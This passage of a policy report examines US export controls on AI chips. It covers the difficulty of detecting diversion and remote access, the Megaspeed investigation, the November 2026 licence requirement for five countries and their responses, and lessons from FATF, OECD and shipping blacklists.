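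The gap of 21 percentage points is therefore not an estimate of smuggling. Someone who wanted to divert chips could still pay from Singapore, though, and would be hard to identify among so many ordinary customers.

Customs records are closer to the physical movement of chips because they cover shipments. But they depend on what the shipper declares, and customs categories often don't separate AI servers from ordinary ones. Purchase records from particular companies are more useful to prosecutors. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes* reports that prosecutors in one Singapore case traced 917 servers with restricted Nvidia hardware through 41 purchases between May 2024 and February 2025. They allege that the two buyers had reason to believe the servers were linked to the seller's criminal activity. Even records this detailed would not show who used the chips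 after they were installed.

### Power, satellite images and inspections

A site's power supply limits how many chips it can run. At Pilz and Heim's rate of about 750 H100s per megawatt, a site with a 10-megawatt connection can run about 7,500. If a host has imported 30,000 H100s and claims they are all running there, about 22,500 must be somewhere else or switched off. Satellite images of cooling equipment, generators and substations can help outsiders estimate a site's capacity, but a large power supply doesn't prove that the chips arrived.

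An inspector can count chips and check their serial numbers, which is good evidence that the chips are where they should be. Both governments and suppliers can do this. Fortune (2025) cites a report that Nvidia asked the server makers Super Micro and Dell to check whether customers in Southeast Asia still had the servers they had bought. An inspection only shows where the chips were that day, and a host could move them the next week. To learn who uses them, the inspector also has to see customer contracts, payments and usage records.

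### Checking a chip's location from a distance

A chip could also help to prove its own location, which would make it possible to check thousands of chips every day. A server at a known place sends the chip a random number. The chip signs it with a secret digital key and sends it back, and the server measures how long this took. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so:

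maximum distance in km = round-trip time in milliseconds × 200 ÷ 2

If a server in Singapore gets a correct reply from a chip in 2 milliseconds, the chip is at most 200 kilometres away. It could be in Johor but not in Shanghai, which is about 3,800 kilometres from Singapore. A reply from Shanghai would take at least 38 milliseconds.

A fast reply proves that the chip is near the server, as long as the key has stayed inside the chip. Anyone who extracted the key could reply from another computer near the server. A slow reply proves little, because the network may be congested. A chip that is switched off or disconnected doesn't reply at all, which would be suspicious if it went on for months but also happens during ordinary repairs.

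The main limitation of location checks for remote access is that they measure the distance to the chip and don't identify its user. The chips INF Tech rented in Indonesia would have passed every day because they were where they were supposed to be. Location checks are therefore promising against diversion but almost no help in finding out whom a host serves.

The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would direct the Commerce Department to require location verification for controlled chips. Sellers would also have to tell BIS if they learned that a chip was in the wrong place or that someone had tampered with it. Like the Remote Access Security Act, the bill lapses if Congress does not pass it by early January 2027.

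### The Megaspeed case

Megaspeed, a Singapore company, rents out Nvidia chips, mainly from data centres in Malaysia. US authorities are investigating it over suspected diversion. It denies all the allegations, according to Thairath, and says that press reports about its business lack verifiable evidence. By late November 2026 no one had announced charges against it. Investigators and reporters have looked at its ownership, purchases, accounts, imports and data centres but still disagree about what happened.

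Company filings described in HeadTopics' *US Scrutinizes Megaspeed Over Nvidia Chip Diversion* show that Megaspeed belongs entirely to Swiftdata, another Singapore company, so a supplier that checked only the direct owner would have found no Chinese headquarters. Further checks would have shown that Swiftdata was created only in October 2023 and had the same office address and the same two listed officers as Megaspeed. They would also have shown that Megaspeed used to be called 7Road International. 7Road is a Chinese gaming company with state-backed investors, and Megaspeed split from it in 2023, according to a New York Times report reposted as World Trade Scanner's *Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales*. Megaspeed's former Chinese ownership is a good reason to ask who controls Swiftdata, though it doesn't prove present Chinese control.

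The filings also did not reliably show who ran the company. Alice Huang was a director only from March to November 2023, according to The Straits Times' *Police probe into Alice Huang found insufficient evidence of offences*. But when US officials interviewed her in June 2025, they described her as the chief executive, and Megaspeed says she left that August. The filings may have been accurate, since a chief executive need not be a director, but anyone who relied on the list of directors would have missed her.

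Megaspeed's purchases were very large for such a new company. Bloomberg reported that it and its affiliates imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware between 2023 and November 2025, according to HeadTopics' *Megaspeed Blacklisted by US for Nvidia Chip Diversion Suspicions*. The company's filings show that its assets grew from $33 million in 2023 to $3 billion in 2024, while it spent less than $1 million in cash on investments. This may be innocent, since equipment leased or bought on credit can appear among a company's assets without any cash changing hands. An investigator would still want to know whether a bank, a supplier or the real customer provided the credit.

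The most serious public evidence concerns missing chips. Megaspeed imported tens of thousands more chips than Nvidia saw when it checked the data centres, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in Ben's Bites' *Sources reveal inconsistencies in Megaspeed's chip inventory*. The missing chips could have been in a warehouse or at sites Nvidia did not visit. Megaspeed could also have sold them lawfully to another company in the region, or someone could have sent them to China.

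Some indirect evidence points towards China. In a 2024 presentation in Mandarin, Megaspeed told investors about a very large cluster "in a specific area", without saying where. According to Crypto News Navigator, investigators then found a Chinese company with the same branding advertising jobs near a site in Shanghai, for work on restricted Nvidia chips. The advertisements suggest a connection between the companies, but don't show whose chips the staff would work on or where those chips came from.

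In February 2025, Singapore's police and customs service began investigating suspected false declarations about server purchases, according to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026). The government says no other country had asked it to act. The companies under investigation had sent servers through Singapore to Malaysia, and the police wanted to know whether the servers had then gone somewhere else. Singapore doesn't enforce other countries' export controls, so its case depends on whether someone lied to a supplier or an official in Singapore.

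The United States had already been investigating Megaspeed. Mint's *US began investigating Singaporean company Megaspeed in 2024* reports that the Commerce Department asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025, and that Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June. BIS and Singaporean officers then inspected the company together on 24 June. Singapore says it first learned of the American interest through this inspection. By then, the two governments had been investigating the company separately for about four months.

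Cooperation doesn't seem to have improved much after that. Singapore says it asked the United States for information repeatedly from July 2025 and received little, according to HeadTopics' *Singapore bars Alice Huang*. In February 2026 its police found insufficient evidence that Huang had committed offences over the declarations, but gave her a stern warning for providing inaccurate information that downplayed her role. The investigation of Megaspeed and six other people continued.

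The basic facts about Megaspeed were still in dispute in November 2026. Malaysia's trade ministry was examining whether the company's subsidiary Speedmatrix had exported chips from the country, according to Tom's Hardware, while the prime minister said there was no evidence that any had left. Megaspeed had hired an American law firm to count its chips but had not said how many it owned or what BIS had examined. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) notes that BIS cited a "significant risk" of diversion when it listed Megaspeed that month, but did not say that any had occurred.

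A full count could settle whether chips are missing, if outsiders trust whoever does the counting, but it would not show who used them. If every chip turned up in Malaysia and Chinese companies had rented them, the smuggling accusation would fail. The dispute would then be whether those rentals were lawful before November 2026, and investigators would need the contracts and usage records to resolve it.

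### How a good test can flag mostly innocent hosts

Suppose a government combines several kinds of evidence into one test and applies it to 400 hosts, 20 of which serve restricted developers. If the test is right for 90% of the hosts in each group, it correctly flags 18 of the 20 and wrongly flags 38 of the other 380.

| | Serves restricted developers | Does not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 18 | 38 | 56 |
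| Not flagged | 2 | 342 | 344 |
| Total | 20 | 380 | 400 |

Only 18 of the 56 flagged hosts, or 32%, serve restricted developers. The test gives so many false alarms because innocent hosts outnumber guilty ones 19 to 1. Even if it were right 95% of the time, as in the experiments on workload classification, half of the hosts it flagged, 19 of 38, would be innocent.

The test is still useful because a flag raises the chance that a host serves a restricted developer from 5% to 32%. That is more than enough to justify asking for customer records. But it is a poor basis for cutting off the host's chips, because about two in three flagged hosts don't serve a restricted developer, and a cutoff could bankrupt a company with large loans.

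A second test can make it more likely that a flagged host serves restricted developers. If the government applies another test of the same accuracy to the 56 flagged hosts, it can expect to flag about 16 of the 18 that serve restricted developers and about 4 of the 38 that don't. About 80% of the hosts flagged by both tests would then serve restricted developers. But this works only if the two tests make different mistakes. If both rely on the same company register, an error in the register will make both results wrong.

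The 90% figure is also probably too high for hosts that conceal their customers, because a test will catch a host whose contracts mention Shanghai much more easily than one that uses a nominee. The two hosts it misses are therefore likely to be the ones that matter most. Some of the 18 it catches may be doing nothing wrong, because they have a licence or stay below the threshold. An investigator has to look at each host's contracts, payments and usage records to find out which ones are breaking the rules.

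## Which countries has the United States named as diversion risks, and how did they respond?

Investigating hosts one at a time is slow, but a government can instead restrict chip exports to whole countries. The United States has tried this twice since 2025. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 sorted nearly every country into three tiers, but BIS never enforced it. The remote access rule of November 2026 named only five countries: Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Sellers now need a licence to send advanced AI chips to any of them, unless the buyer is American or has an American parent.

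### Three tiers for the whole world

According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, the AI Diffusion Rule was meant to keep advanced AI from malicious actors while allowing access to large clusters of chips for countries and companies that accepted certain security measures. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year Review and 2026 Mid Year Update* (2026) describes the rule as a global licensing framework whose terms depended partly on a country's tier.

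The top tier was the United States and 18 partners, such as Japan, Germany and Taiwan, which could buy almost freely. China and the other arms-embargoed countries were in the bottom tier and could expect refusal. All other countries were in the middle tier, each with a general cap of 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027, or about 50,000 H100s. Small orders, up to 26.9 million TPP a year for each customer, needed no licence and did not count towards the cap.

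A company could avoid the cap by becoming a "validated end user". Once BIS had vetted its security and customer checks, the company could import chips without a separate licence for each shipment. Companies from top-tier countries could get this status for data centres in many countries, but could keep no more than 7% of their AI computing power in any one middle-tier country. A company with a million H100s could have put up to 70,000 of them in Malaysia.

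Several American allies objected to being in the middle tier, which included 17 of the European Union's 27 members, among them Poland and Portugal. The European Commission protested that the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk. Poland, a NATO member, and Switzerland also complained. The tiers also divided the EU's single market, since a German company could buy chips freely for a site in Germany but would have faced a cap for a site across the border in Poland.

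On 13 May 2025, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule, two days before companies had to start complying with most of it. BIS said the rule would have stifled innovation, burdened companies and damaged relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status". The Jakarta Post's *US to halt Nvidia AI chip shipments to Chinese firms outside China* (2026) traces a gap in the controls on Chinese companies abroad to this decision. BIS had no replacement ready and formally rescinded the rule only in November 2026, when it published the remote access rule.

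All five countries named in November had been in the middle tier, which was the default for most of the world and implied no particular suspicion, whereas the new rule singles them out.

### What sellers to the five countries must do

BIS says the five present a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". The licence requirement covers shipments to these countries and transfers within them, so a Malaysian host that sells its used chips to another Malaysian company may need a licence. Exame's *Por que o Brasil entrou na lista dos EUA para chips* (2026) ("Why Brazil went on the US list for chips") says the requirement also applies to servers made in other countries with US technology.

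A seller needs no licence if the final recipient is headquartered in the United States or has an ultimate parent there, but the seller must send BIS a monthly report. The report must identify the parties and give the equipment's technical specifications and final destination, according to Correio Braziliense's *EUA impõem restrições à exportação de chips de IA para o Brasil* (2026) ("US imposes restrictions on exports of AI chips to Brazil"). Other controls still apply, as Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer point out, so an American cloud company in Johor remains subject to the worldwide limit on serving restricted developers.

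For everyone else, BIS decides case by case. Asianet Newsable's *US Tightens Restrictions On Remote Access To Advanced AI Computing Power* reports that BIS will consider how effective the destination's export controls are and how well the country coordinates with it on enforcement. A careful host in Indonesia could therefore find it harder to get a licence because of weaknesses in Indonesian law that it cannot change.

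The new requirement is stricter for small buyers than the AI Diffusion Rule would have been. Under the old allowance for small orders, a Malaysian university could have bought more than 200 servers a year, each with eight H100s. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) confirms that BIS has revoked that allowance, so the university may now need a licence for a single server. A large buyer might do better than before, because the new rule sets no national cap.

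The Secretary of Commerce can add countries after consulting either the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser. BIS also says that if countries "tolerate evasion", it may restrict imports from them, require more licences for chips or lower their status in the US export control system. Import restrictions could hurt a country far more than losing some chips, especially if it sells a lot to the United States.

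BIS doesn't say in its summary of the rule how a country can get off the list, and A&O Shearman likewise mentions only the power to add countries. Without a stated standard to meet, a government can only guess from the licensing criteria that better export controls and more cooperation would help.

### Is the United Arab Emirates a sixth country?

BIS named five countries as diversion risks. The United Arab Emirates is not one of them, though Holland & Knight describe a new licence requirement for it, with an exception for certain preapproved entities.

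In July 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) moved the UAE into Country Group A:5, a group of close partners. It also approved the UAE's government and certain companies to receive advanced AI chips without a licence, according to its *News and Updates*. Other companies in the UAE still needed one. According to A&O Shearman, the remote access rule restores an older licence requirement for several country groups but leaves out countries in A:5, so it has to name the UAE to keep the July arrangement in place.

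Holland & Knight are right that some shipments to the UAE need a licence, but it is misleading to call this an expansion to a new country. The UAE also gets better terms than Malaysia or Brazil, because applications for the UAE have a presumption of approval, while those for the other two get case-by-case review.

The UAE's upgrade also shows what can persuade Washington to relax its controls. BIS cited the country's commitment to preventing diversion, but also its military partnership with the United States and its promise to make matching investments in American AI infrastructure. Malaysia could adopt similar export controls much more easily than it could develop a similar military partnership.

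### What evidence did BIS give?

BIS gave one reason for all five countries. Último Segundo's *EUA passam a exigir licença para venda de chips avançados ao Brasil* (2026) ("US to require licence for sale of advanced chips to Brazil") quotes BIS as citing "concerns" that controlled equipment is being diverted to countries and entities of concern. CNA's *Why is the US targeting Southeast Asia* notes that Washington has not published a detailed explanation for each country.

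Outsiders can compare only the publicly known cases. Maria Monica Wihardja of the ISEAS–Yusof Ishak Institute, a research centre in Singapore, also compares the four Southeast Asian countries' laws in CNA's *US chip export curbs test Southeast Asia’s AI ambitions*. Indonesia, for instance, relies on scattered customs and trade laws, so a company may be able to re-export imported goods without clear legal consequences.

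| Country | Prominent public cases | What the cases concern | Export control law, according to Wihardja |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malaysia | Megaspeed's subsidiary Speedmatrix; large sites in Johor with Chinese tenants | Suspected diversion; remote access | Yes |
| Singapore | Prosecution over the stated destination of Nvidia servers; Megaspeed | Suspected diversion | Yes |
| Indonesia | INF Tech's rental of about 2,300 chips | Remote access | No dedicated law |
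| Thailand | The White House's allegation about Moonshot | Unclear | Not fully implemented |
| Brazil | None | None | Not in her comparison |

The evidence of diversion is fairly strong for Malaysia and Singapore, though much of it is unproven. It is weaker for Indonesia, where the best-known case is a rental. The worldwide control on hosts already covers such rentals, so they don't explain why Indonesia needs a special requirement. BIS could reply that a country with no dedicated export control law is risky even if nobody has yet caught a smuggler there.

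Brazil's place on the list is the hardest to explain. Matthias Hendrichs, who advises AI companies from Singapore, told CNA that most reported cases of the past two years passed through Southeast Asia. National Law Review says the four Southeast Asian countries were regularly among the ten largest importers of AI chips, out of proportion to their economies, and doesn't mention Brazil. BIS may have intelligence that it can't publish. Without that intelligence, Brazilians have little way to tell whether their country was listed for past diversion, future plans or some unrelated reason.

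### Singapore offers inspections

Singapore responded within a day. On 17 November 2026, Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said his government could facilitate American checks on companies in Singapore, according to HeadTopics' *US Tightens AI Chip Exports to Singapore and Malaysia*. He promised firm action against businesses that use the country to circumvent other countries' export controls or break Singapore's own laws.

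The same day, Josephine Teo, the minister for digital development and information, met Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS. They agreed to follow up on practical arrangements for "continued trusted access" to American technology for users in Singapore. Approved companies could eventually find it easier to get licences, though neither government announced any terms.

Wong also said that Singapore knows exactly how data centres on its territory use their advanced chips. This may well be true, but most of the chips that buyers in Singapore pay for go to other countries. Inspectors who counted every chip in Singapore would not find a server that a Singaporean company had paid for and sent to Johor. They would learn more from the company's purchase and shipping records, so the value of Wong's offer depends on whether the checks include those records.

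### Malaysia promises compliance and asks for evidence

Malaysia's position changed in November. On 10 November, before BIS released its rule, trade minister Johari Abdul Ghani said Speedmatrix was not under investigation because there was no "credible evidence" or formal foreign request. The Straits Times' *Malaysia working with Singapore, US against chip smuggling* reports that by 13 November his ministry was checking with customs whether anyone had re-exported chips. The ministry also denied having cleared Megaspeed or Speedmatrix.

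On 18 November Johari told operators that they had to follow American rules if they wanted American chips. Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* reports that he planned to inform all 117 approved data centre projects of the requirements once Washington had officially explained them. But he said "we cannot simply accuse", because he had seen no documents showing that data centre tenants had traded the chips.

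His deputy, Sim Tze Tzin, later told parliament that Malaysia would conduct its own review under Malaysian law, according to Malaysiakini's *Malaysia to review AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports, says deputy minister*. Malaysia accepts that a seller can set conditions on its chips but doesn't treat American suspicion as proof that a Malaysian company broke the law.

The government also had little information of its own, because Malaysia requires no licence to import AI chips and doesn't make data centres disclose their users. On 1 December Johari told parliament, "We do not even know who is importing these chips," according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to enforce curbs*. He had asked Washington for a list of the importers. His earlier statement that he had seen no evidence of re-exports is weak reassurance, because his officials had no list of imports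 to check against.

It is also unclear how much of the industry serves Chinese customers. Industry sources told The Straits Times that about half of Malaysia's 1.4 gigawatts of capacity does. Second finance minister Amir Hamzah Azizan said in The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls* that Western companies generally dominate the country's "hyperscalers", the largest cloud operators, and use the capacity mainly for themselves. Both accounts could be right if Chinese customers rent mostly from smaller hosts or from companies such as DayOne.

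Nvidia requires its Malaysian cloud partners to provide some customer information and to limit their Chinese business to 49% of the services they offer. This is just under the 50% share at which BIS considers a restricted company the "primary" user of a data centre. But a host with 10,000 H100s could rent 4,900 of them to Chinese companies within Nvidia's limit, more than six times the number at which a host now needs a licence to serve those companies.

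### Brazil objects to unequal treatment

Exame reports that Brazil's government set up a task force to measure the rule's effect. The strongest objection came from ABES, an association of about 2,000 Brazilian software and technology companies, which said the rule could create unequal competition between Brazilian companies and the subsidiaries of American ones.

In *Entre Washington e Pequim* ("Between Washington and Beijing", 2026), Juliana Antonelli, a director of the Brazilian institute Atlantos, accepts that the United States has a serious security reason to restrict chips, but argues that the list signals distrust and makes Brazil's decisions about its own infrastructure depend on a foreign power. Any country that relies on imported chips has this dependence, but a licence requirement adds to it by letting the US government refuse each purchase.

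### What could the requirement cost?

Investors in Malaysia began selling before BIS released the rule. YTL Power, whose parent group is one of Nvidia's cloud partners, lost an eighth of its market value, or 5.5 billion ringgit, in the week of 10 November. The Straits Times attributes the loss to investors gauging the company's exposure to Megaspeed, so the loss is a poor measure of what the five-country requirement will cost.

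In the Malaysian bank CIMB's worst case, data centres suffer six months of disruption and developers postpone a quarter of the capacity under construction. CIMB estimated that this would lower Malaysia's economic growth in 2027 by 0.19 percentage points.

This effect is small for an industry that accounted for 123.5 billion ringgit of approved investment in the first nine months of 2026, more than a third of the national total. One likely reason is that much of the money goes on imported chips and servers, which add little to Malaysia's own output. Approved projects also take years to build, and companies may never build some of them. Individual owners, lenders and builders could still suffer severe losses.

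### Does the requirement punish honest hosts?

A country-wide requirement burdens hosts that have done nothing wrong, because it applies to a Malaysian hospital's supplier as well as to a host that hides Chinese customers. Hendrichs expects it to affect telephone companies, research institutes and national AI projects that want to own their chips, and to cause months of delay for new projects by companies with Chinese links.

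Delay alone can be expensive, even for a host that has never had a Chinese customer. If a host has borrowed $200 million at 8% interest to put up a building, waiting three months for chips costs it $4 million in interest. Lenders may also hold back the rest of the money until they know when the chips will arrive.

BIS can fairly answer that it has required licences, not banned sales. If it approves honest buyers within a few weeks, most of the harm will be paperwork. But BIS has not promised a deadline, and its criteria include the quality of the country's laws and the buyer's conduct. An honest host would have a much better case for quick approval if BIS gave more weight to the host's conduct.

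### The advantage for American cloud companies

The exemption gives American companies an advantage over local competitors. If Microsoft and a Brazilian company both order 1,000 H100s for data centres in São Paulo, Microsoft's supplier has to send a report, while the Brazilian company's supplier has to wait for a licence. The Brazilian company can rent from Microsoft in the meantime, so people in Brazil can still use AI, but they may lose the chance to own the data centres and earn the rent.

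The security argument for the difference is that BIS can more easily demand records from a company with an American parent, and can punish the parent if the subsidiary breaks the rules. An American company also has more to lose at home from a serious violation.

But an American headquarters is weak evidence of whom a company serves. Oracle's reported deal with Tencent, since cancelled, was for 100,000 chips. A Malaysian host that serves only local universities seems less risky, yet it needs a licence and Oracle doesn't. BIS could keep most of the security benefit while exempting any company that passed an inspection, much as it planned to do with validated end users in 2025 and has done for approved companies in the UAE.

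The American advantage may not last. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer notes that President Trump has talked about restricting American companies' data centres abroad, though it isn't clear what he intends to do.

### Is the list a bargaining chip?

BIS released the rule on 16 November, days before Trump was due to meet Xi Jinping at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen. Josh Gilbert, an analyst at the trading platform eToro, told CNA that this could give Washington a "fresh bargaining chip". Trump could offer to relax the rule in return for something from China.

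The timing fits that explanation, but there is another. The Megaspeed scandal had peaked the week before. National Law Review also describes the rule as "long-awaited", so officials had probably been working on it for some time. The five-country requirement was still in force at the start of December, so if Washington planned to trade it away in Shenzhen, it had not yet done so.

There is better evidence that the United States uses access to chips in its dealings with host countries. BIS linked the UAE's better treatment to military cooperation and investment as well as to preventing diversion. Miller & Chevalier also observe that BIS had mainly used export controls for national security, but increasingly used them as a tool of foreign policy in 2025 and early 2026.

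Malaysia has a further reason to worry about this, because its trade agreement with the United States has an article on aligning with American export controls. Wan Ahmad Fayhsal, an opposition member of parliament, asked whether Malaysia would have to follow any American sanctions on China, which accounted for 17.7% of Malaysia's trade in 2025. The trade ministry had already said that, under a separate article on import restrictions, Malaysia would need to act only on matters of shared concern, though the two countries could easily disagree about what those are.

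Using the list in negotiations would make it less informative, though the diversion risk would be just as real. A country could get off the list by making a trade concession without strengthening its customs controls.

### Will the five countries turn to Chinese chips?

A country that can't rely on American chips has a reason to look for others. Eduardo Araral of the National University of Singapore told CNA that Southeast Asian countries should resist a forced choice between the United States and China and keep their options open. Those options would presumably include buying Chinese chips.

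Malaysian hosts can't replace their Nvidia chips with Huawei's on a large scale yet, because China is short of good chips itself. That shortage is why Chinese companies rent in Malaysia, so a host that switched would be offering them chips they already find inadequate.

The more serious risk, in the longer term, is that China will have its own chips to export. Liu Han-Wei of Singapore Management University expects the restrictions to strengthen China's resolve to develop them, and Araral agrees that they could speed up its efforts. If China succeeds, buyers who have waited months for an American licence may be more interested in its chips. It would be hard to tell how much the five-country list contributed, because China has had strong reasons to develop its own chips since the 2022 controls.

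In their early responses, Singapore offered inspections and Malaysia told its companies to comply. Both governments seem to think they will gain more by keeping access to American chips than by looking for substitutes.

### Does naming countries lead them to reform?

Malaysia is the best evidence that pressure on host countries works. In July 2025, after allegations of chip smuggling, it began requiring a permit to send US AI chips out of the country. In November 2026 Johari said data centres would have to disclose their chip imports and power use. The government also promised to tell operators not to host, lease space to or otherwise serve companies that the United States had blacklisted.

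These measures would help, especially in combination. An export permit does little by itself, because a smuggler won't apply for one. But if customs officers know that a host imported 10,000 chips and had permits to send 500 abroad, an inspector should find 9,500 on site. If there are only 6,000, the host has to explain what happened to the other 3,500. The planned disclosure of imports would give Malaysia the number of chips imported, which it lacked when it introduced the permit.

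It is less clear that naming Malaysia caused these reforms. The permit came 16 months before the five-country list, so pressure can produce reforms without a list. The November measures came after the list, but also after the Megaspeed scandal, the blacklisting of individual companies and a fall in Malaysian share prices. Malaysia had begun its customs checks by 13 November, three days before BIS released the rule.

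The list could still give governments a reason to act after the scandal fades. Liu points out that it links licensing decisions to the effectiveness of each country's export controls. If BIS does approve applications faster for countries with better controls, local companies will have a good reason to lobby for stronger controls. Wihardja calls the restrictions "a good wake-up call" and suggests that Indonesia could pass a dedicated export control law and Thailand could implement the framework it already has.

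The five-country requirement also produces some of the information that Malaysia says it needs. Suppliers must now either apply for a licence or file a monthly report for each covered shipment, so BIS should soon have a good record of who is importing advanced chips into Malaysia. Washington could respond to Johari's request with little effort by sharing that record, at least with officials it trusts to keep commercial information confidential. But Singapore's complaint that it received little American help with its Megaspeed investigation suggests that Malaysia can't count on Washington to share it.

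The listed countries would have a stronger incentive to tighten their export controls if BIS published a standard for leaving the list. Singapore already has an export control law and cooperates with American inspectors, while Indonesia has no dedicated law. BIS put both under the same requirement, so Indonesian officials might reasonably wonder what a new law would achieve. The five countries could ask BIS to publish such a standard during the comment period, which runs until 19 January 2027.

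## Do country blacklists work better than tests of conduct?

Governments were publishing lists of countries to fight money laundering, tax evasion and unsafe shipping long before BIS named five countries as diversion risks. Some of the lists put real pressure on listed countries, but how much good that did depended largely on how a country got onto the list and what it had to do to get off.

### Money laundering

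The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering and terrorist financing, keeps two public lists. Countries on the "grey list" have serious weaknesses in their controls but have agreed to fix them. For countries on the "black list", FATF calls for extra checks on customers and, in the worst cases, countermeasures. The grey list had 22 countries and territories in June, according to FATF's *Jurisdictions under Increased Monitoring* (2026). Four left in October and none joined, leaving 18. The black list has only Iran, North Korea and Myanmar, according to National Law Review's *FATF Removes Four Countries from Its Grey List* (2026).

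FATF and its regional partners periodically assess each country's laws and how well they work. FATF's *High-risk and other monitored jurisdictions* gives numerical triggers for a closer review, such as 20 or more poor ratings on FATF's 40 recommendations, or a low rating for effectiveness in at least 6 of 11 areas. A country can also come under review because it won't allow its results to be published, or because a FATF member nominates it over a specific risk. Nominations leave more room for politics than the ratings do.

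A country with poor ratings has a year to improve before FATF may list it. If it makes too little progress, FATF agrees an action plan with its government and checks progress at meetings three times a year. Once the country has completed nearly all the plan, FATF visits to confirm that the reforms are real. According to FATF (2025), the members then decide by consensus whether to remove the country from the list. A few unwilling governments could therefore, in principle, delay a removal.

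Côte d'Ivoire took two years to get off the FATF grey list. allAfrica's *Côte d'Ivoire Exits Fatf Grey List After Financial Reforms* (2026) reports that FATF listed the country in October 2024, found in June 2026 that it had substantially completed its reform plan, and removed it on 30 October after a visit. The reforms included better bank supervision and better access to information on who owns companies. Bulgaria, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Monaco left the list on the same day. Countries can't get off the list just by waiting. The Tribune's *FATF countries agree on global action against evolving financial crime threats* (2026) reports that FATF also warned Vietnam about its slow progress.

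Showing that listing causes reform is harder, because a government may have wanted to improve its laws anyway. *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* (Morse, 2019) found that listed countries were more likely than others to adopt laws against terrorist financing that met FATF's standard. This is fairly good evidence that listing affects legislation, but it doesn't show that terrorist financing fell afterwards.

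Studies disagree about how listing a country affects capital flows. Kida and Paetzold (2021), in *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, estimated that a country's capital inflows fell by an average of 7.6% of GDP when FATF grey-listed it. Some of this very large drop may reflect other troubles the countries had at the time, though Kida and Paetzold tried to control for these. Kudrle (2009), in *Did Blacklisting Hurt the Tax Havens?*, looked at earlier lists and found no substantial and consistent effect on banking in and out of the havens. Banks may have paid less attention to lists in those years.

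If grey-listing does reduce inflows, it is mainly because banks and investors choose to be careful. According to National Law Review, FATF doesn't ask banks to apply extra checks to every customer with a link to a grey-listed country. But a foreign bank with few customers in such a country may find it cheaper to drop them all than to assess each one, so an honest exporter could lose its account along with a money launderer.

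### Tax havens and the twelve agreements

In April 2009 the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, sorted 82 jurisdictions by their willingness to give foreign tax authorities information on request. OECD (2009) put 40 in the top category. Another 38 had committed to the standard for sharing information but had not yet put it into practice. The bottom category had only Costa Rica, the Philippines, Uruguay and Malaysia, which was included because of its offshore financial centre on Labuan. All four moved up within days by promising to propose the necessary laws, according to the Financial Transparency Coalition's *Four more countries commit to OECD tax standards*.

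To move from the middle category to the top one, a jurisdiction had to sign twelve agreements to exchange information. The Cayman Islands already had eight. The day before the list came out, an OECD notice announced that the Caymans had signed agreements with seven Nordic economies. Three of the seven, Denmark, the Faroe Islands and Greenland, are parts of the Kingdom of Denmark.

Some havens also signed agreements with one another. Thirteen havens could each have reached twelve by signing 78 agreements among themselves, and none would have had to give Germany or the United States any information about German or American taxpayers. No group went that far, but the rule would have allowed it because it counted agreements regardless of whether the partners needed the information.

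The list was very successful if judged by the number of agreements signed. Jurisdictions in the lower categories had signed almost 500 by August 2010, according to the OECD's *Promoting Transparency and Exchange of Information* (2010). ITPA, an association of tax planners, describes a "crash campaign" by Austria, Belgium, Luxembourg and Switzerland to sign with at least a dozen partners each. The Cook Islands and Liberia had no agreements in April 2009, but OECD (2011) listed both in the top category two years later.

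The effect on hidden money was much smaller. *The End of Bank Secrecy?* (Johannesen and Zucman, 2014) found that the agreements led some customers to move their deposits from havens that had signed many to havens that had signed few, but found no significant return of money to the customers' home countries. The OECD's Global Forum on tax transparency later began reviewing whether countries actually exchanged information, which is a better test but takes much more work.

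The list also shows signs of bargaining. A footnote to China's place in the top category excludes its "Special Administrative Regions", Hong Kong and Macau, because they had committed to the standard. Other places that had committed but not yet acted were named in the middle category, but Hong Kong and Macau were not placed in any category.

### The European Commission's list of 2019

In February 2019 the European Commission adopted a list of 23 countries and territories with weak controls on money laundering. EU banks would have had to check payments involving them more thoroughly. The list went beyond FATF's and included Saudi Arabia and four US territories: American Samoa, Guam, Puerto Rico and the US Virgin Islands. The US and Saudi governments objected, and within a month the EU's member states unanimously rejected the list. They said the process had not been transparent or respected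 the listed countries' right to be heard.

This was a fair complaint, because a government can't correct or dispute a weakness until someone explains it. But the member states probably wouldn't all have felt so strongly about procedure if the list had contained only small, poor countries. FATF has been able to list Bulgaria, an EU member, perhaps because its slower process gave Bulgaria an action plan and a clear way off the list.

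### Shipping

The Paris Memorandum of Understanding (Paris MoU) is an agreement between 28 maritime authorities, mostly European, to inspect foreign ships in their ports. (Russia's membership is suspended.) If an inspector finds serious defects, the authority can detain the ship until the owner fixes them. The Paris MoU uses the results to put each country where ships are registered (their "flag") on a white, grey or black list.

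Paris MoU's *Explanatory note* (2026) gives the formula for the two limits that separate the lists:

black limit = N × p + 0.5 + z × √(N × p × (1 − p))

white limit = N × p − 0.5 − z × √(N × p × (1 − p))

N is the number of inspections over three years, p is the accepted detention rate of 7%, and z is 1.645, the value for 95% statistical certainty. A flag with more detentions than the black limit goes on the black list, and one with fewer than the white limit goes on the white list. The rest go on the grey list.

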